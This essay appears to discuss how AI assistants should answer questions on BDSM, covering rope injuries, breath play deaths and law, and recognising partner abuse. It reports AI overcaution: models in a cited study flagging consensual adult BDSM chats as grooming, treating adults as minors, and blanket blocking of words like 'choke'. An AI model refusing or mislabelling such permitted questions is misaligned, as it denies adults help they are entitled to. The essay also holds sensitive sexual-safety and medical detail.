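The disclaimer is accurate, but the man could agree with all of it and still carry out his plan unchanged. Longer warnings aren't automatically better, but the specific one starts with the fact most likely to change his plan, in case he stops reading there. It also gives his girlfriend a way to spot the injury. Self Suspend's *Nerve Damage* explains that symptoms appear further down the limb than the rope that causes them, so a beginner whose fingers tingle may check the wrists and leave the band on the upper arm in place.

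The main recommendation follows Self Suspend's *Rope Placement to Help Prevent Nerve Damage*, which advises beginners to consider avoiding tight or weight-bearing rope around the middle of the upper arm. The advice on when to see a doctor is slightly stricter than that of Ubie Health, a commercial health site, which recommends medical attention if numbness lasts beyond one to two days and prompt care if weakness increases or the person can't move their wrist or fingers. Seeing a doctor early helps because the doctor can support the limp wrist while the nerve heals, as happened with the 110 kg man, so that the hand doesn't stiffen in a bent position.

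Nobody appears to have tested whether warnings like the second one prevent more rope injuries than the disclaimer does. The argument for them is that a warning can only work by changing what people do, and the disclaimer contains almost no specific instructions.

One or two sentences on where to aim are enough for a first spanking. For a long caning scene, the assistant should add that anyone who passes red or dark urine afterwards, or very little urine, should go to an emergency department immediately and tell the staff about the caning.

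### Would detailed advice encourage beginners?

A developer might worry that detailed safety information makes a dangerous activity seem manageable and leads more people to try it. The usual reply is that people will try it anyway, and will know less if the information is withheld. No study seems to have tested either claim by giving the information to some people and not to others. *Prevalence and Demographic Correlates of “Rough Sex” Behaviors*, which reports on a nationally representative American survey, calls for research into how people first learn about these practices.

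The objection has a little indirect support. Drouin and colleagues expected people who used safewords more often to cause fewer accidental marks, but they caused slightly more. Perhaps having a way to stop made them bolder. However, the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. People with more experience also used safewords more, and they may have left more marks simply because they had more intense scenes.

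There is somewhat better evidence that ignorance doesn't stop people. The figures from Herbenick and colleagues imply that at least four in five Americans who had tried bondage had never taken a class about sex, although they may have read a book or watched videos. Knowing the danger doesn't always stop people either. The woman who lost the use of her hand for five months went back to a similar suspension 17 months after recovering, and later had a third injury. But in the Kynk 101 survey, about a quarter of people who had had an accident were put off the activity, and another quarter did more research before trying again. A frank description of wrist drop is less vivid than the injury itself, but it may well deter some people too.

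Which effect matters more depends on how much the advice reduces the risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 couples will tie each other's wrists whatever an assistant says, and 4% will be injured. If good advice halves that to 2%, it reduces total injuries unless it persuades at least 100 more couples to try it. Now suppose 100 couples will try suspension, and advice lowers their injury rate only from 10% to 8%. Then 25 more couples would cancel the benefit. The objection is therefore stronger for suspension in a box tie, where even careful placement doesn't remove the danger, than for a wrist tie, where leaving some slack prevents most of it.

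The calculation counts every extra injury against giving advice, which we don't do for other hobbies. A climbing guide may well increase the number of climbers who fall, but we usually let readers decide whether climbing is worth the risk.

An assistant can also separate warnings from instructions. Learning that a limp wrist means the person must be let down immediately hardly makes anyone more tempted to try suspension, but a complete set of rigging steps might. The assistant can reasonably explain the hazards and emergency signs to everyone and leave the rigging to a teacher who can see the rope. The BC Centre for Disease Control (2016) similarly encourages clinicians to discuss harm reduction with kinky patients and ways to adapt an activity to a medical condition. The Centre evidently thinks the benefits outweigh the risk of encouraging the activity, but it offers no measurements to prove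 this.

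## Breath play and sexual strangulation

Breath play means restricting a person's breathing, or the flow of blood to the brain, for sexual pleasure or as part of a BDSM scene. It includes pressing on the neck and cutting off air in other ways. An assistant has more reason for strong caution here than with any other common kink, because breath play can kill within minutes and no known method makes it safe.

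### Choking, strangulation and breath play

In medicine, choking is a blockage inside the airway, such as a piece of food. Strangulation is pressure on the outside of the neck that reduces or stops the flow of blood or air. People who talk about "choking" during sex almost always mean strangulation. Kink communities also say "breath play" or "breath control", and researchers use all of these terms and several others. *Experiences and Perceptions of Risk Among Australian Men* uses "sexual strangulation" because the term makes the erotic setting clear and matches medical and legal usage.

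People disagree about what to call the practice because each term gives a different impression of it. Most people say "choking", but that sounds milder than "strangulation". "Strangulation" makes the danger plain, but it also suggests domestic violence, and many people who enjoy the practice would reject that description. "Breath play" implies that only breathing matters, but pressure on the neck can also restrict the blood supply to the brain, so someone who can still breathe may be in danger.

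An assistant needs to understand all three terms. If a woman writes that her boyfriend choked her last night and her throat still hurts, an assistant that takes "choked" to mean a blocked airway might give her useless instructions for dislodging food. The assistant can reasonably use the person's own word and say once that it means strangulation.

### Who does it

Choking is now common among young adults, most of whom have probably never belonged to a kink group. *Acute blood biomarker responses to consensual sexual choking/strangulation in young adult women* cites nationally representative American surveys in which more than 30% of women aged 18 to 29 said a partner had choked them during consensual sex. Debby Herbenick's team surveyed 4,168 US undergraduates, and *Choking/Strangulation During Sex* reports that 26.5% of the women and 6.6% of the men had been choked the last time they had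 sex.

Australian figures are higher still. *Prevalence of Sexual Strangulation/Choking Among Australian 18–35 Year-Olds* reports that 56.9% of participants had been choked at some time and 50.5% had choked a partner. Participants generally viewed these experiences positively, so an answer that describes choking only as violence may seem ignorant to many users.

But bad effects are also common. About one in five American women who had been choked reported at least one change in consciousness, such as dizziness, blurred vision or passing out. Among college women who had ever been choked, 37% had been choked more than five times.

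### Seventeen deaths

*How safe is BDSM?*, the 2021 review of deaths mentioned earlier, found 17 cases published between 1986 and 2020. Strangulation caused 15 of the deaths. Of the other two people, one suffocated and one bled to death while drunk. The dead were nine men and eight women, and their recorded ages ranged from 23 to 49.

In nine of the cases, neither partner was a novice, and in three the partners had discussed resuscitation beforehand (the review's results section counts only two). In all three, the surviving partner attempted it, but the other person died. In another case a third person was watching, but he had no knife and couldn't free the two women in time, and one of them died.

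The reviewers conclude that a lack of knowledge "correlates" with these deaths, but their cases don't support that, since in none of them were both partners recorded as beginners. They also link the deaths to alcohol and drugs, which were present in eight of the 13 people with a toxicology report. Drinking plausibly makes strangulation more dangerous, but the review has no comparison group of people who drank and survived.

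The 88.2% figure probably overstates the share of deaths caused by strangulation. The reviewers used general search terms such as "BDSM and death", but they also searched for "sexual asphyxia" and "asphyxiophilia" by name and didn't do the same for rope suspension or electricity. Even so, they would have to have missed a great many other deaths for strangulation to be a minor cause.

None of this gives the chance of dying on any one occasion. Published case reports cover only a fraction of actual deaths, and a surviving partner may hide the equipment or make the death look solitary. As a rough check, a German study in the review found three deaths during BDSM among 16,437 autopsies over 25 years. Given how many people now choke each other, most occasions clearly don't end in death. The reasons for caution are that the harm is severe and there is no reliable way to prevent it.

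### Looking for injury to the brain

Researchers have also studied whether repeated choking harms people who survive it. Huibregtse, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Frequent and Recent Non-fatal Strangulation/Choking During Sex*, examined how having been choked was associated with women's brain activity during memory tasks. Hou, Huibregtse and colleagues (2023), in *Structural brain morphology in young adult women who have been choked/strangled*, studied the thickness and shape of the brain's outer layer.

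According to Head Topics' *UK Bans Extreme Pornography*, the law professor Clare McGlynn cites brain scans and blood tests as evidence of a serious risk of brain damage, and compares repeated strangulation with repeated concussion in contact sports.

The comparison is reasonable as a hypothesis, but a difference between women who are often choked and women who aren't could have other causes. The first group might drink more, have had more concussions, or have suffered more violence from partners. A difference on a scan also doesn't necessarily mean an impairment that a woman would notice. Women choked five or more times are also twice as likely to report symptoms of depression, anxiety, loneliness and sadness as women who have never been choked. Choking might contribute to these symptoms, but women who are already depressed may be more likely to be choked, or to agree to it when they don't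 want it.

The biomarker study, published in January 2026, has a stronger design for detecting immediate effects. In this randomised crossover study, each woman takes part under both conditions, in random order, and the researchers compare her two sets of results. Her history of drinking or concussion is the same both times, so it can't easily explain a difference. However, a short-lived change in the blood wouldn't prove lasting damage.

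Researchers need to follow people for years to find out about lasting effects. *Longitudinal brain health and neurological correlates of sexual strangulation in young adults*, published in April 2026, sets out a plan for such a study and reports that little evidence exists to inform clinical guidance or sex education. An assistant can say that repeated choking may injure the brain and that researchers are investigating it, but it shouldn't tell a woman who has been choked twice that she has brain damage.

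### The law on strangling a consenting partner

In England and Wales, intentionally strangling someone has been a specific offence since June 2022, with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament added it to the Serious Crime Act 2015. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Non-fatal strangulation or non-fatal suffocation*, explains that the offence requires no particular level of force and no injury.

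Consent is a defence unless the person suffers serious harm and the partner either intended that harm or was reckless about it. "Serious harm" includes "actual bodily harm", which means any hurt that interferes with someone's health or comfort and is more than "transient and trifling". This limit follows *R v Brown*, a 1993 case in which the House of Lords held that consent is generally no defence to causing injuries of this kind.

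Suppose a woman asks her boyfriend to choke her, and she is hoarse and in pain for a week afterwards. Her consent protects him if he did not intend serious harm or recklessly risk it. If he knew the danger and went ahead, a court might well find that he was reckless. A clear warning from an assistant could therefore be used as evidence against him, but that doesn't justify withholding it.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess or publish a pornographic image that explicitly and realistically shows strangulation or suffocation. Possession can lead to two years in prison and publication to five. The offences took effect in England and Wales on 6 November 2026, as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today*. They cover AI-generated images if a reasonable person would think the people shown were real, according to *The Crime And Policing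 Act 2026* (2026) by the law firm PCB Byrne.

People who took part in the strangulation or suffocation have a defence if nobody was harmed without consent and they shared the image only with one another. A couple in England may therefore be allowed to keep a film of themselves but not to post it. The Act's separate provision for Scotland is stricter, since its defence applies only if the participants didn't really strangle or suffocate anyone. Both provisions concern images, so they don't cover a written answer about the dangers of strangulation.

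Queensland's offence of choking, suffocation or strangulation applies mainly within domestic relationships, carries up to seven years in prison, and requires the act to be without consent. The Queensland Law Reform Commission's *Education, accountability and support* (2025) recommends replacing the non-consent requirement with a defence of affirmative consent for strangulation during sex. It also recommends that courts trying sexual offences treat restricted breathing or blood flow as evidence that the person didn't consent, unless other evidence rebuts this. The government tabled the report in the state parliament in February 2026, but the recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

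The English and Queensland offences don't cover every case of choking between consenting adults, so an assistant would be wrong to tell an adult in either place that it is always a crime. It also shouldn't suggest that consent always makes it legal.

### Three ways to answer

Suppose a man writes, "My girlfriend likes being choked during sex. How do I do it safely?" An assistant could simply refuse:

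"I can't help with that."

It could discourage him, explain why, and tell him what to do in an emergency:

"I'd advise against it, because there is no known safe way to do it. Choking during sex is strangulation. Pressure on her neck can cut off blood to her brain even if she can still breathe, and it can kill her within minutes. Most people who do this survive, but nobody can tell you the odds, and some people have died with an experienced partner who knew resuscitation. If she passes out, you should let go immediately and call an ambulance, even if she wakes up. If she isn't breathing normally, you should start CPR. She also needs urgent medical help if she has trouble breathing or swallowing, a hoarse voice, a bad headache, blurred vision, confusion, or weakness on one side. These symptoms can start hours or days later, even if there is no mark on her neck. If she likes feeling controlled,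 you could ask her about holding her wrists or giving her orders instead."

Or it could give the same warning and then explain how to strangle her with less danger, including where to press, how hard and for how long. This is detailed harm reduction, meaning advice that accepts the practice and tries to make it less dangerous.

### The case for refusing

The argument for refusal is that strangulation can kill, no method is safe, and any discussion of it makes it seem more normal. The first two premises are well supported. *Our Consultation Paper*, a fact sheet from the Queensland commission, warns that even brief or partial restriction can have serious effects, which may be delayed and leave no visible injury. Some BDSM communities ban breath play, and some kink educators hold that no method is safe. Bernie Ryan, who runs the UK's Institute for Addressing Strangulation, says in Wells's *Strangulation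 in porn set to become illegal*, "Our research shows there is no safe way to strangle."

The third premise is much weaker. An answer that opens with advice against choking and describes how people die is unlikely to make it attractive. The man already knows that choking exists, and his girlfriend has asked for it. If the assistant refuses, he won't learn that choking can kill her while she is still breathing, or that she should see a doctor if her voice is hoarse the next day.

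He may not realise that the refusal is about danger. If the same assistant has refused to discuss handcuffs or a threesome, he has good reason to think it is just prudish.

Refusing to answer could do the most harm when the user may be a teenager, which is also when refusal is most tempting. The Institute for Addressing Strangulation found that 43% of sexually active 16- and 17-year-olds in its survey had been strangled or choked during sex, according to LBC's *Ban on strangulation and incest in porn to come into force*. An assistant shouldn't coach a 16-year-old in sex, but it can tell her that choking is dangerous, that she can say no, and when to get help.

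### The case for detailed harm reduction

Supporters of detailed advice argue that many people will choke each other whatever an assistant says, that people who know more will do it less dangerously, and that adults are entitled to take risks they understand. The first claim is probably true. In the earlier discussion of rope, similar reasoning supported practical advice about wrist ties.

The second claim is the weak part of the argument. Someone tying a wrist can leave slack and stop when the thumb tingles, but strangulation has no equally dependable precaution or early sign. The person being strangled may pass out before she can use a safeword. QLS Proctor's *QLRC non-fatal strangulation report makes 18 recommendations for reform* (2026) quotes Fleur Kingham, who chairs the Queensland commission, as saying that "surprisingly little pressure" can do damage. Because an injury may not show,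 a man who has choked his girlfriend ten times without obvious harm could easily conclude that he has learned to do it well.

Detailed instructions could strengthen that false confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that instructions reduce the danger each time by 10% for couples who would choke each other anyway. If those couples feel safer and do it 20% more often, the expected harm rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Nobody knows the real figures, and there is no good evidence that instructions reduce the danger by even 10%.

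RACK requires honesty about the danger that remains, though it might also seem to require the details. If no known method removes much of that danger, telling adults so gives them what they need to decide. They remain free to go ahead, and the assistant doesn't have to claim knowledge that researchers lack.

### People who try it alone

Some sex educators, including Amp Somers, worry that people who can't get an honest answer about choking themselves will experiment alone, where nobody can call an ambulance if they pass out. The German autopsy study gives some reason for concern, since deaths during solo sexual practices made up 0.13% of the autopsies, about seven times the share for BDSM with a partner. This doesn't tell us whether solo strangulation is riskier each time, because nobody knows how many people do it or how often. It also doesn't show that anyone tried it because they couldn't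 get an answer.

This is a strong argument against refusing to answer, but it does little to justify giving instructions. An assistant can tell people never to do this alone, and advise against tying anything around the neck or mixing choking with alcohol or drugs, without explaining how to do it with a partner. These warnings are a limited form of harm reduction, and they fit in an answer that discourages the practice. The assistant must make clear that following them doesn't make choking safe, because five of the 15 people who died of strangulation in the fatality review died from pressure by a partner's hands or arm.

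Plain discouragement therefore seems the best of the three answers. It gives the man the facts most likely to change his mind and tells him how to respond if they don't. Its main weakness is that someone who has often enjoyed being choked may dismiss the warning as scaremongering, which is why the sample answer admits that most people survive. No study seems to have tested whether such an answer changes what people do. If someone later showed that a particular precaution prevented most injuries, the argument for leaving it out would be much weaker.

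### Strictness about other kinks

Someone might argue that if an assistant is right to discourage breath play, it should discourage the rest of BDSM to be on the safe side. But the reasons for strictness here are specific to breath play, and most of them don't apply to common forms of bondage and impact play:

| | Strangulation | Tying wrists on a bed | Spanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that matters most | Death or brain injury | Nerve injury to the hand | Bruising, or a stray blow |
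| Early warning | Unreliable | Usually tingling or numbness | Pain |
| Ability to say stop | Can disappear quickly | Normally intact | Normally intact |
| Effective precaution | None known | Slack, scissors, staying in the room | Careful aim and moderate force |

The fatality review is consistent with this, since 16 of its 17 deaths involved strangulation or suffocation. An assistant can't apply the evidence on strangulation to other practices just because they are all called kink.

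The category is also misleading in the other direction. A couple who choke each other during otherwise conventional sex face the same danger as a couple who do it in a dungeon. An assistant that warns people who mention BDSM but treats choking as ordinary for everyone else is responding to the label, and it leaves some people at risk without a warning.

Martial arts are a harder case for equal treatment. Judo and jiu-jitsu students also learn to apply pressure to the neck, and many assistants would probably discuss the technique. The Queensland commission recommended a defence for strangulation in "socially acceptable" activities, including sport, where the conduct is reasonable. A critic could fairly ask whether sport gets better treatment because it is safer or because it is respectable. Supervision, sobriety and a partner trained to let go at a tap may well make it safer, but confirming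 this would take injury data. Without that data, an assistant should at least warn a judo student that neck pressure can cause serious harm.

The new pornography law may already have encouraged excessive caution. Alex Davies-Jones, a justice minister, told LBC that the law "isn't about criminalising harmless sexual preferences". Yet Head Topics reports that the platform iWantClips said it would remove 17 categories of fetish content to comply, including trampling fantasies, and that many probably fell outside the offence. A developer could make the same mistake by blocking every question that contains the word "choke", including one from a woman who wants her partner to stop choking her.

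## Telling consensual dominance from partner abuse

A woman who tells an assistant she wants her partner to stop choking her may be describing abuse, even if the couple call it kink. An assistant that misses this leaves her without help, but one that assumes abuse whenever one partner obeys the other will misjudge many people who are happy with their relationships.

### What counts as abuse

*Intimate Partner Violence among Colombian Population* distinguishes physical abuse, such as hitting, from economic abuse, such as stopping a partner from working, and psychological abuse, which is the use of words or behaviour to harm or control. It sets BDSM apart from abuse because neither partner feels mistreated. That can't be the only test, because the article also notes that psychological abuse often goes unnoticed.

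Coercive control is a pattern of domination, isolation and intimidation through which one partner takes away the other's freedom. It is a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. West Northamptonshire Council's *Coercive or controlling behaviour* lists typical conduct, including cutting someone off from support, removing their means of living independently, regulating their everyday behaviour, and threatening or humiliating them. According to Leeds City Council's *What is coercive control?*, the conduct must be repeated or continuous, and the perpetrator must have known, or ought to have known, that it would seriously affect the victim.

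Couple therapists in focus groups for *Is It Safe Enough?* made a similar distinction between violence that enforces a "regime" and violence that erupts when an argument gets out of hand.

Some submissives ask their partners to regulate their behaviour and humiliate them, and a few ask for a whole system of control. A list of acts therefore can't show whether a relationship is abusive.

### Four marks of consent, and where they fail

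The National Coalition for Sexual Freedom (NCSF), an American group that campaigns for kinky and non-monogamous people, surveyed practitioners in 2012, and 82% agreed that mutual consent is the main difference between BDSM and abuse (Wright and Guerin, 2019, *Consent Counts Survey*). But an outsider can't observe consent directly and has to look for signs of it. *The Role of Consent in the Context of BDSM*, a review by Dunkley and Brotto (2019), collects the signs that clinicians and community groups use, four of which matter most.

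**The partners negotiated beforehand.** Dunkley and Brotto point out that couples who know each other well often negotiate less, so a missing discussion proves little. A written agreement doesn't prove much either. *Esophageal rupture through extreme sadomasochistic practice* describes a woman who nearly died after her partner inflated a gag that she had accidentally swallowed. Investigators found a "slave contract", but the court couldn't establish whether she had consented, and it sent her partner to prison.

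**Either partner can stop without penalty.** This test is harder to apply to consensual non-consent, in which someone gives up the right to withdraw consent for a scene or a whole relationship. Practitioners disagree about it. In the 2012 survey, 96% agreed that a person can revoke consent at any time, but 36% agreed that the ability to revoke it depends on the relationship, so at least three in ten agreed with both. Nearly half (48%) thought an adult of sound mind should be able to agree to a scene with no safeword. A submissive who has a safeword may still fail to use it because she wants to please her dominant or is too dazed to speak.

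Whether partners respect each other's limits helps distinguish consensual dominance from abuse, but it isn't conclusive. A well-meaning beginner can break a limit by mistake, and an abuser can control a partner's money without breaking any limit the couple discussed. Limits agreed under pressure are also poor evidence of consent.

**Consensual dominance involves no fear or isolation outside the scene.** Dunkley and Brotto cite criteria by Jozifkova under which healthy couples can tell BDSM from everyday life, where their hierarchy is only mild. Round-the-clock power exchange doesn't meet these criteria, because one partner is meant to follow the other's rules all day. Isolation is also an ambiguous sign, because stigma makes people secretive. The NCSF's questions for detecting abuse include whether people feel free to discuss their practices with anyone they choose, and a "no" to any question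 counts as a possible sign of abuse. But in a later NCSF survey, 71% of respondents weren't comfortable talking to family or co-workers about BDSM.

Bodily signs have similar problems. Dunkley and Brotto cite the physician Charles Moser's advice that bruises on the face and defensive marks on the forearms rarely come from BDSM. But accidents during a scene can mark the face, and an assistant usually has only the user's description.

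Abusers can also use the language of kink to excuse abuse. A man might tell his girlfriend, "You agreed to be my submissive, so you can't refuse," and call his rages "discipline". Dunkley and Brotto warn that some people claim an interest in consensual BDSM to legitimise assault. The term "rough sex" causes the same confusion in newspapers and courts. *Masochist or Murderer?* describes it as now covering both consensual acts and violence.

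The second mark works best when we apply it to the whole arrangement instead of a single scene. A woman who has agreed to follow rules all day, or to do without a safeword for an evening, can still be free to say later that she no longer wants to live this way. If she would face threats, violence or the loss of her home for saying so, her earlier agreement doesn't make the arrangement consensual. But some people have never tried to change the rules and may not know what would happen if they did.

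### How often partners break limits

The NCSF's surveys show that kink communities don't always live up to their ideals. *Consent Violations Survey* (Wright, Stambaugh and Cox, 2015) reports on the second survey, which ran in 2014. *Sexual Violence and Nonconsensual Experiences Among Alt-Sex Communities’ Members* (Wright, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a third, which covered kink, polyamory, swinging and related communities.

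| Survey | People who took part | Reported a violation |
|---|---|---|
| NCSF, 2012 | 5,667, of whom about 4,100 answered these questions | 33% had a limit or safeword ignored |
| NCSF, 2014 | 4,598, mostly American | 29% had a limit or safeword ignored |
| Wright, Bowling and colleagues | 2,996, in several countries | 26% had a nonconsensual experience within these communities |

These are lifetime figures for people the NCSF reached mainly through its own networks and kink websites. People who had suffered a violation may have been more eager to answer, while those who had left the scene because of one may never have seen the survey. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how many kinky relationships are abusive, let alone how many conversations with an assistant concern abuse.

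In the 2014 survey, women were more than twice as likely as men to report a broken limit (31% against 13%). Asked why it had happened, 33% of those who answered said that someone had manipulated or coerced them, and 26% blamed a predator. Accidents, misunderstandings and lack of skill together accounted for about 30%. Another 7% said it was part of how they and their partner played and that they were ultimately all right with it. About 31% hadn't been sure at the time whether it was a violation, so a user who asks an assistant "Does this count?" may be unsure rather than in denial.

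Far fewer people admitted breaking someone else's limits (129, or nearly 3%). Of the 97 who gave a reason, 24% called it part of the dynamic, about three times the share among people whose own limits had been broken, and 30% called it a misunderstanding, about twice the share. None called themselves a predator. The contrast is a good reason to doubt any single account, even though the two groups weren't describing the same incidents.

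In the Netherlands, KinkyMinds' *CONSENT! A study of consent violations in de Dutch BDSM-scene* also found that partners regularly ignore limits and safewords, though the people affected don't always experience this as abuse. *CONSENT!* criticises the NCSF's 2012 report for not going beyond its headline figures.

Wright, Bowling and colleagues found that 34% of respondents reported a sexual assault as an adult outside these communities, and 26% reported a violation inside them. This doesn't show that kink is safer, because the respondents may have spent many more years outside the communities than in them, and a sexual assault isn't the same as a broken limit.

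Belonging to a kink community also doesn't guarantee careful habits. In *Sexual Consent Norms in a Sexually Diverse Sample*, participants who practised BDSM said that discussing consent was more common in their circles, but the main analysis found no difference between them and other participants in whether they had discussed it with their most recent new partner. *Running the Yellow Light*, a thesis with 1,118 participants, found negligible differences in consent between people who practised BDSM and people who didn't. An assistant shouldn't take a user's fluency in kink terms as evidence that either partner follows the rules.

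### The feminist objection to consent

Some feminists think consent is the wrong test, or at least an inadequate one. Dunkley and Brotto cite Andrea Dworkin and Susan Griffin for the view that BDSM gives people an acceptable outlet for sexual aggression against women. A broader version of the argument concerns what a woman's "yes" can show:

1. Consent makes an act permissible only if the person could realistically have refused and wasn't brought up to want her own subordination.
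2. In an unequal society, many women depend on men for money or safety, and learn early that submission is attractive.
3. A woman's consent to a man's domination is therefore suspect, even if she gives it gladly.

The argument explains why women take the submissive role more often than men, which negotiation and safewords can't address. In the 2014 survey, 1,621 women and 512 men described themselves as submissive (roughly 64% of the women and 31% of the men who took part). That gap would be surprising if the preference had nothing to do with gender.

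One reply to this argument is that if unequal pay makes a woman's consent to a spanking suspect, it should also make her consent to marriage or conventional sex suspect. Some feminists accept that conclusion, but then the argument gives an assistant no reason to be more cautious about kink than about marriage.

It also fits some couples badly, such as a woman who dominates her husband, or two men, and the gap between the sexes isn't universal. In *Childhood Sexual Abuse, Adult Attachment Styles, and Involvement in BDSM Practices*, Selič and Jug (2025) surveyed 318 Slovenians and found that the men were more involved than the women in both submission and dominance. However, they had posted the survey on a BDSM forum after too few practitioners responded, which may have affected who took part.

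Selič and Jug also found that people who had suffered sexual abuse as children tended to practise and enjoy submission more. The study can't show that the abuse caused the desire, though a critic could take it as evidence that it did. Where a desire came from also doesn't settle whether an adult can act on it freely, just as we don't usually tell someone who became a nurse after a childhood illness that she didn't choose her job.

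Dunkley and Brotto cite a study by Klement, Sagarin and Lee as evidence against the claim that BDSM is an outlet for aggression towards women. The study compared 57 BDSM practitioners with 60 students and 68 people from an online task website, and found that the practitioners were less likely to blame victims or accept myths about rape. But these attitudes were self-reported, and Dunkley and Brotto caution that stigma may make practitioners especially keen to give a good impression.

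The strongest reply is that it's disrespectful to tell a woman her considered "yes" doesn't count because society has shaped her, since this takes a decision away from her in the name of her freedom. The objection still has force when the inequality is specific. Someone who would lose her home by refusing isn't choosing freely. In the 2012 survey, 94% of practitioners said that consent isn't valid if someone obtains it by threatening to remove housing, money, the relationship or contact with loved ones. An assistant can use that part of the feminist argument by asking what a user would lose by saying no, without assuming that every submissive woman is a victim.

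### What an assistant can't see

A therapist worried about a couple can talk to each partner alone, notice if one of them flinches, and compare this week's story with last month's. An assistant normally has only one person's typed account and may have no record of earlier conversations. A chat often begins with an isolated incident, but *Counteract the gaslighting* reports that survivors of sexual violence by partners said such incidents couldn't be fully understood apart from the wider pattern of control.

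The user may be a victim, a perpetrator or neither, and may not know which. Assistants tend to side with the user, which makes abuse harder to recognize, because a controlling man can describe his wife's fear as disobedience and get sympathy.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) describes how abusive partners often monitor phones and shared accounts. A frank answer can therefore put a victim at risk if it stays in her chat history. In the study, experts assessed how four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, answered questions about such monitoring, and judged some of the recommendations inaccurate and ineffective. If she suspects that her partner reads her messages, the assistant can suggest that she continue on a device he has never had access to.

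### Two marriages with the same rules

Suppose two women, Anna and Beth, send an assistant the same message: "My husband and I have a 24/7 D/s relationship. He sets my bedtime, approves anything I spend over £20, and I ask him before I see friends. Last night I broke a rule and he caned me. Is this okay?"

Both agreed to the rules, signed a contract and chose a safeword. Questions about any of these would produce the same answers. The following questions would separate them:

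| Question | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if you say, on an ordinary day, that you want to drop a rule? | They drop it, as they did with her bedtime when she worked nights | He says a real submissive doesn't get to choose, and threatens to throw her out |
| Has he ever stopped you from seeing a friend? | No, she asks because she enjoys asking | Usually, and she last saw one in March |
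| Could you get money tonight without him? | Yes, her wages go into her own account | No, he keeps her bank card |
| What happened the last time you used your safeword? | He put down the cane and fetched a blanket | He finished the strokes first |
| Are you afraid of him when you aren't playing? | No | Yes, when she hears his car |

Anna's husband has authority because she keeps giving it to him. Beth's husband uses the same rules to cut her off from friends and money, and she can't safely end the arrangement. Her answers match much of the legal description of coercive control, but an assistant can't make a legal finding and has heard only her side.

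The first question is the best to start with because it tests whether the whole arrangement is voluntary. Asking all five at once would feel like an interrogation. Anna's answers may also be less clear than these. She might say she has never asked to drop a rule, or give reassuring answers because her husband is sitting beside her.

Suppose a husband writes, "My wife keeps using her safeword to get out of punishments. How do I make her take the rules seriously?" He could be an abuser or a beginner who has misunderstood what a safeword is for, but the assistant doesn't need to decide which. It should tell him to stop every time she uses the word, and to ask her later, outside any scene, whether she still wants punishments. It shouldn't help him make her comply.

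### Forty real cases and 190 false alarms

A developer might prefer to build a detector that flags conversations likely to involve abuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask about power exchange and 50 of them are in abusive relationships. The detector catches 80% of the abusive cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 40 | 10 | 50 |
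| No abuse | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 230 alarms are right, or about 17%. The detector is fairly accurate on each kind of conversation, but there are 19 times as many harmless ones, so even a modest error rate on those produces most of the alarms. For half its alarms to be right, it would have to wrongly flag only about 4% of harmless conversations instead of 20%.

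The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common abuse is in the conversations being checked. If the detector ran only on conversations in which the user had mentioned being afraid of their partner, and 400 in every 1,000 of those involved abuse, it would raise 320 true alarms and 120 false ones, so about 73% of its alarms would be right. Fear of a partner is therefore a much better reason for concern than the word "submissive".

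Flagging possible abuse can be justified even when most alarms are false, because missing a victim can do more harm than a false alarm. A missed victim may go on living with someone dangerous, while a false alarm may only annoy someone. *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* quotes Evan Stark, who analysed such relationships in his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, as calling coercive control the most dangerous context in which women are abused. The invented example has 4.75 false alarms for every true one, so flagging does more good than harm if the benefit of helping one victim outweighs the harm of about five false alarms.

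The harm from mistaking consensual dominance for abuse depends on how the assistant responds. Adding a sentence about where to find help does almost no harm to a contented couple. Wrongly telling a woman that her husband is abusing her, or ending the conversation, does far more harm, and may discourage her from asking again when she might need help.

### Six models asked to look for grooming

*Not Everything Is Online Grooming* (Prosser and Edwards, 2024) gives some idea of how models raised false alarms. The researchers gave six models transcripts of eight conversations that the researchers judged not to involve grooming (building trust with someone in order to exploit them sexually). Two were consensual BDSM chats, and the prompts stated that both participants were adults. The researchers asked each model eight questions about each transcript, ten times each, which produced 3,840 answers.

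They scored the models' assessments from +2 (no risk found, with good analysis) to −2 (definite grooming found, with harmful reasoning). The wording of the question made a large difference. These are the scores for the submissive participant, averaged over the two BDSM chats:

| Model | "Is this person at risk?" | "Is this person at risk of online grooming?" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 2.00 | 0.05 |
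| ChatGPT 4 | 2.00 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.65 | −0.45 |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.55 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 1.50 | −0.10 |

Every model did worse when the question mentioned grooming. Most were also more likely to report grooming when asked about the submissive participant than about the dominant one. Claude 3 sometimes treated the adults as minors and advised one of them to speak to a "trusted adult". It could call the chats unacceptable even when it recognised them as consensual BDSM, which is a value judgement rather than a mistake about risk. Both versions of ChatGPT mostly gave the adults good advice and respected their preferences.

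The experiment contained no real grooming, so a model that never found any risk would have scored well, and the results can't show which model would best protect a victim. Prosser and Edwards also favoured users' autonomy when they scored the answers. Their "non-grooming" label is more debatable for two other transcripts, which contained sexual chat between minors. All six models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants.

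The wording of a prompt may still matter. If a developer tells a model to look for abuse in every conversation about kink, it may find abuse that isn't there. A user could get the same effect by asking "Is my dom abusing me?" instead of "How do we make this work?"

### Offering help without a verdict

An assistant can avoid most of the costs of a false alarm by not raising one. It could answer the message from Anna and Beth like this:

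"In some couples, both people are happy living by rules like these, so the rules alone don't tell me whether yours are okay. What happens if you tell him, on an ordinary day, that you want to drop one? You should be able to do that without being threatened or hurt. If you can't, or if you're afraid of him, a domestic abuse helpline can talk it through with you. You don't have to call it abuse or decide to leave before you contact them. If he checks your phone, it's safer to use one he can't get into."

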